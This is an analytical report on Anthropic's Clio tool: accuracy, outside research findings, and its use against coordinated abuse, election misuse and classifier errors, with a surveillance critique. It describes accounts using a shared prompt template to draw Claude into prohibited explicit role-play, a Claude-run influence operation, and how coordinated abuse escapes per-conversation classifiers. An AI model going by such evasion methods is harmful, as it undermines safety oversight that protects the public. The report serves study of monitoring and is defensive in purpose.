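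Fixed categories make errors easier to measure but don't prevent them. On 5,000 synthetic transcripts, the model chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time. Task accuracy fell to 64% for transcripts that didn't contain the wording of the label. These figures are lower than Clio's 94%, but the model had 34 fields and 7,262 tasks to choose from, while Clio had only 20 categories.

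### What the outside researchers found

Stanford had finished a write-up when Anthropic announced the pilot's results on August 26, 2026. Oxford and METR had only early results.

The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted, and users usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of copying it. Friction was common, but the group considers much of it productive because it led people to clarify what they wanted.

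The finding about consequential work depends on how broadly Claude interpreted the definition. An email to a colleague affects someone else, so a broad reading could include a lot of routine office work. A count of conversations also doesn't show how much of their consequential work people give to Claude, because the data doesn't include the work they do without it. If Claude's judgments are roughly right, the finding does show that people bring it more than trivial tasks, but the 2024 accuracy tests didn't check this kind of judgment.

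The Oxford group found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. They became more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric. The relationships among states such as frustration, absorption and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of everyday internet browsing.

These are correlations, and the cause could run either way, since a friendly user may get a warmer reply. Another problem is that Claude judged both the user's feelings and its own behavior from the same transcript, so it might have rated both sides as warm if the conversation seemed pleasant overall. Asking users how they felt would be a better test.

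To measure how much time coding agents save, and whether newer models save more, METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and compared this with the time the task actually took. Early results suggest that newer models speed up work significantly more than older ones. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers.

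A correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. If Claude always guessed twice the true time, its guesses would correlate perfectly with the truth, and METR would still report double the real speedup. The comparison between models is more reliable, because a constant error like this affects both models equally. It could still be wrong if people gave the newer model different kinds of tasks and Claude's estimates were less accurate for those.

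METR's question overlapped with Anthropic's internal research on coding agents, so readers may eventually have two analyses of similar data to compare. For its own work, Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people.

### Who can check the results

AI companies decide which usage data to release, and researchers have complained that this means nobody can check the companies' reports. Guo's MIT Technology Review article, *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, quotes Anka Reuel, a computer science PhD candidate at Stanford: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?*, from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, also points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and others share only aggregate analyses, without the underlying data.

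The pilot partly answers Reuel. Outsiders chose the questions and can publish results that Anthropic dislikes, and anyone can download the aggregate data they received. Anthropic also disclosed that its removals affected less than 5% of conversations in each study, too few to have reversed a finding about three-quarters of the conversations.

But the pilot didn't give anyone outside the company a way to check the data itself. Anthropic chose the groups, drew the samples, ran the tool and had the final say on what to share. The researchers had to take Claude's labels on trust. The pilot also left out business customers, who may use Claude quite differently. Ai2's complaint still applies, because the released data consists of cluster descriptions and counts.

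Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, all collected with users' consent between 2023 and 2025. The conversations are between 5,000 people and 52 models, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, so researchers can compare different companies' products, which they can't do with a study of Claude alone. Guo also quotes the project's other leader, Shayne Longpre, who says that no single company's report "tells the whole story".

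The Observatory is too small and too old to check Clio's results. Each study in the pilot had about ten times as many conversations, all from 2026. People who agree to share their chats also may not be typical users, so if the Observatory's figures differed from Clio's, it would be hard to tell whether Clio was wrong or the two groups of users were different. Independent researchers could check Clio more directly by running its published prompts on recent conversations donated by Claude users and comparing the labels with what people wrote.

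## How Clio is used against misuse and election abuse

Anthropic also uses Clio to catch people who break its rules, and for that it needs to know whose conversations are in a cluster. In safety work it runs Clio without the minimum cluster size or the privacy auditor, as Tamkin and colleagues explain, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The minimum size could otherwise hide a small network of accounts, and the auditor would remove a cluster that pointed to one company, even if that company was breaking the rules.

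### Who can see what

Anthropic's published research with Clio in 2024 left out business customers, but its safety runs included some traffic from the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Some accounts were exempt, such as those of trusted organizations whose agreements don't let Anthropic retain their data.

Under the rules Anthropic described in 2024, only a small number of authorized staff can see the results. They look first at the cluster names. Anthropic's announcement of Clio gives "incite hateful behavior" as an example of a name that would call for a closer look. Designated members of the Trust and Safety team can then read flagged conversations in a secure environment and decide whether to act against the accounts. Anthropic said in the announcement that, "at this time", it doesn't ban anyone automatically because of a cluster.

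Anthropic calls Clio "privacy-preserving", a description that fits its research use much better than its safety use. The finding that private information fell to undetectable levels came from clusters that had passed all four safeguards, so it doesn't apply to safety runs. Claude presumably still leaves private details out of its summaries, but authorized staff can open the conversations. Clio limits how much they read, because they open conversations only when a cluster gives them reason to. That is an improvement on reading transcripts at random, but the people in those clusters aren't anonymous.

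### Finding coordinated accounts

Some abuse is visible only across many conversations. Nobody would object to one person asking for twenty search keywords about garden furniture, but if 300 accounts ask for much the same keywords in the same week, they probably belong to one operation. A reviewer reading the conversations one at a time would pass them all, and so would a safety classifier, an automated model that flags conversations that may break the rules.

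Clio puts these requests in the same cluster because their summaries have similar embeddings, even when the users' wording differs. The number of accounts in the cluster gives staff a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove coordination, since 300 students with the same homework question would produce a similar cluster. Staff have to look at the accounts to tell the two apart.

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases from 2024:

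- **Search-engine spam.** Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. Staff concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and removed them in or after late September. No single conversation had broken the rules.
- **Explicit role-play.** Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt template to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic prohibits such content but generally doesn't ban an account for one violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated.
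- **Resale of access.** A large amount of traffic from several accounts looked suspicious, and staff found that the account holders were selling access to Claude without permission.

According to Tamkin and colleagues, simple text matching would have missed several of these attempts. The spam case is the most convincing, because the content was harmless and only the pattern revealed the spam. The resale case is less convincing, because ordinary usage counts can detect heavy traffic from a few accounts, and the paper doesn't explain what Clio added.

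The cases show that Clio can find coordinated abuse, but not how reliably. Tamkin and colleagues chose them as examples, and don't say how many accounts were involved or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent. Without the second number, readers can't tell how many clusters staff investigate for each real network they find.

### Monitoring a new feature

Clio's other main safety purpose is to find problems nobody anticipated. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Claude picked out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of them to look for risks its tests had missed.

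Tamkin and colleagues report that the Trust and Safety team used the results to refine its safety measures, understand the harms better and act against some accounts. They don't name any harm the team hadn't expected. The case is evidence that Clio was useful for monitoring the launch, but not that it found an "unknown unknown", the paper's term for a risk nobody had thought to look for.

Clio is also a poor tool for finding a single, very serious act, because it finds patterns across many conversations and one extreme request won't form a cluster of its own. Turning off the minimum cluster size doesn't solve this, because k-means puts every conversation into some cluster, and the cluster's description reflects what most of its conversations are about. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also note that Clio can't prove that a kind of abuse is absent. For single acts, Anthropic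 has to rely on Claude's refusals and on classifiers that check conversations individually.

### Elections in 2024 and 2026

Before the 2024 US general election, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations that Claude had identified as related to US politics, voting or democratic participation. Staff reviewed the resulting clusters for signs of harm. Most clusters were benign, such as explanations of the US political system and help with academic data analysis. Staff examined some others more closely, often by running Clio again and reading a limited amount of material, and removed some accounts.

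Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material. The company's rules at the time prohibited this even if the material was honest. Tamkin and colleagues had listed more alarming possibilities, including targeted disinformation and impersonation of election officials, but don't report finding either.

Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that in about two-thirds of the election-related conversations, users asked Claude to explain or analyze politics. It also reports that the company took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the year, including warnings, and bans for some repeat violators. It doesn't say how many of these actions began with Clio. Some probably didn't, because the company first used Clio on elections around the US vote, after India, Mexico, the United Kingdom and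 others had voted.

Anthropic published a more detailed analysis before the 2026 midterms. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that it used a random sample of 250,000 US consumer conversations from September 21–27. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), covers Election Day.

| Period | Conversations covered | Politics, broadly defined | Elections or voting |
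|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 overall | All Anthropic products | not given | under 0.5% |
| Weeks before the 2024 US election | All Anthropic products | not given | just over 1% |
| September 21–27, 2026 | US, Claude.ai | 5.75% | 0.51% |
| Election Day 2026 | US, Claude.ai | about 10% | over 5% |

The two rows for 2026 are comparable, and they show that the share of conversations about elections rose roughly tenfold in six weeks. The comparison with 2024 is much weaker because the 2024 figures include traffic from developers' software and average over weeks rather than covering the busiest day.

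The estimate depends even more on how politics is defined. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026, put politics at about 0.5% of US conversations. Anthropic's 5.75% also includes public policy, social issues and questions about government services, which probably explains most of the gap. The outside analysis found the share was about 20% higher in states with primaries in May, so both sources show interest rising near a vote.

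Both also found that people mostly wanted information rather than advice on how to vote. In September, requests for such advice made up about 0.01% of US conversations, according to Anthropic. By the election, people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures.

Anthropic found violations of its election rules in about 0.002% of the September conversations, or five in the sample. However, EconoTimes notes that the 0.01% figure for voting advice is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If Anthropic calculated the 0.002% figure the same way, the sample may have contained only one violation.

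With numbers this small, the result depends on how well Claude recognizes a violation. Wrongly flagging just one conversation in 10,000 would have produced 25 false violations, so either Claude raised very few false alarms or someone checked them. Missed violations would have been harder to notice. A rate of 0.002% would still mean 2,000 violations in 100 million conversations.

The low rate also doesn't show that misuse has fallen since 2024, because the rules have changed. By April 2026, Anthropic prohibited deceptive campaigning but treated writing campaign content as a legitimate use. Most of the removals in 2024 were for things like honest campaign leaflets, which would probably not count as violations now. After the vote, Anthropic said that misuse had "remained rare". That is plausible as a share of conversations, but a few people can still do a lot of harm, as a case from 2025 shows.

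### Clio in the threat-intelligence reports

Anthropic's threat-intelligence team investigates serious misuse and publishes some of its cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), dated March but published on April 23, says the investigators used Clio, classifiers, and hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual conversations and then summarizes the summaries. The report credits these methods together for all its cases, so readers can't tell which method led to which case.

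The most unusual case was a business that sold political influence, using Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and Twitter/X for clients in several countries. Claude wrote replies in the voice of each invented person and decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. No post went viral, but the business seemed to want long-term engagement instead. Anthropic thought the messages were consistent with state-backed campaigns but couldn't confirm a link to any state.

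Clio should be good at finding this kind of operation, because hundreds of similar requests to draft political comments for different personas stand out even if each one looks ordinary. The operation also weakens an argument Anthropic had made four months earlier, that chatbots carry a lower risk of amplification than social media because they mostly talk to one person at a time. In this case, the operator used the chatbot to run social media accounts.

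The same report describes an attempt to break into security cameras with leaked passwords, a recruitment scam aimed at job seekers in Eastern Europe, and a novice who built malware beyond their own skills. Anthropic banned the accounts in all three cases but didn't confirm that any had succeeded.

Later reports describe other ways of finding misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) covers many accounts that North Korean workers used to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. Anthropic discovered these accounts through public reporting and found more by exchanging information with partners. In another case, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. In response, Anthropic began developing a classifier for this type of activity and added another detection method. The report's description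 of this case doesn't mention Clio.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The account of that campaign doesn't credit Clio under its old or new name. The investigators may have used it without saying so, but the public evidence for Clio's part in major investigations comes mainly from the March 2025 report, which gives it part of the credit.

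### Checking the safety classifiers

Clio can also show where Anthropic's classifiers make mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a random sample of Claude.ai conversations. For each cluster, they compared Claude's average rating of how concerning the conversations were with the share the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

The two methods broadly agree, but one accounts for only about half the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Agreement on individual conversations could be lower, since averaging over a cluster removes much of the random error. The disagreements make the comparison useful. If the classifiers flag a large share of a cluster that Claude rates as harmless, the flags are probably false alarms.

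Many of the false alarms came from job seekers who wanted help with their résumés. Résumés are full of personal details, so the classifiers may have misclassified these requests as attempts to track somebody. Programming questions about security and networks also caused false alarms, as did the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, which list weapons and the damage they do.

Clio also found several kinds of prohibited content that the classifiers often failed to flag. Claude may still have refused these requests, or another safeguard may have blocked them.

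Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct. They had some reason to, since the ratings had matched human reviewers' fairly well, but the method can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers both make. They also don't report how much the classifiers improved afterwards. Even so, this may be the easiest safety use of Clio to defend, because it can spare innocent users from false accusations, and engineers can learn that résumés cause false alarms without knowing who wrote them.

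### The surveillance objection

A government could use a tool that finds every account discussing a subject to list its critics, and a company could use one to watch its customers. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that misuse of Clio could interfere with privacy or civil liberties. They say Anthropic guards against this by strictly limiting access, keeping as little data as it can, and having Clio collect summaries rather than whole conversations.

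They also argue that the technology isn't new, since companies have clustered and charted their data for years. That is true, but reading millions of private conversations used to be too expensive for almost anyone, and Clio makes it cheap. That expense protected people whose conversations a company had stored, and systems like Clio remove that protection.

Tamkin and colleagues counted Clio's lack of analysis by geography among the protections against misuse, but that protection has since lapsed, because the midterm analysis depended on geographic data. Counting political conversations across the whole United States is harmless, but the same feature would help someone who wanted to single out the residents of one region.

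Anthropic's internal access rules also don't resolve the concern about governments, because a court can order a company to hand over the data it has. Deleting data is a better protection, since a company can't hand over records it no longer has. The experts Anthropic consulted raised the issue of government access, but the paper mentions this only in passing and doesn't say how Anthropic would respond to a court order.

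The paper's better safeguard against wrongful bans is that people review the evidence before acting. Review matters because clusters are imprecise. If Anthropic banned all 1,000 accounts in a cluster, each with one conversation, the 3% error rate from the accuracy test suggests that about 30 of them might have done nothing resembling the cluster's description. The descriptions also tend to overstate harm, so reviewers may start with a worse impression than the conversations deserve. Tamkin and colleagues give no figures on how often reviewers clear an account or reverse a ban.

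Some users may trust Claude less once they know Clio exists. Tamkin and colleagues respond that disclosing the system is better than running it in secret, and that the public benefits from the findings. Disclosure lets people decide what to tell Claude, but they still can't check how staff use the account-level results. The Imperial College audit covered only clusters from research use, where the risk to individuals is lower.

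Anthropic consulted civil society organizations and experts in privacy, safety and civil liberties while developing Clio. The paper says their comments led it to test more languages, explain the privacy mechanisms more clearly and identify priorities for research. These changes are useful, but none restricts what safety staff can do. The paper's account of the consultation doesn't name the organizations or say whether any of them objected to using Clio for safety work.

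Anthropic's classifiers already check conversations for violations, so it would still monitor them without Clio. Clio adds the ability to connect people who have each done nothing wrong on their own. Anthropic caught the spam network this way, and a government would need the same ability to find a protest movement. The case for using Clio for safety therefore depends heavily on who has access and what they are allowed to look for, and so far only Anthropic can check either.
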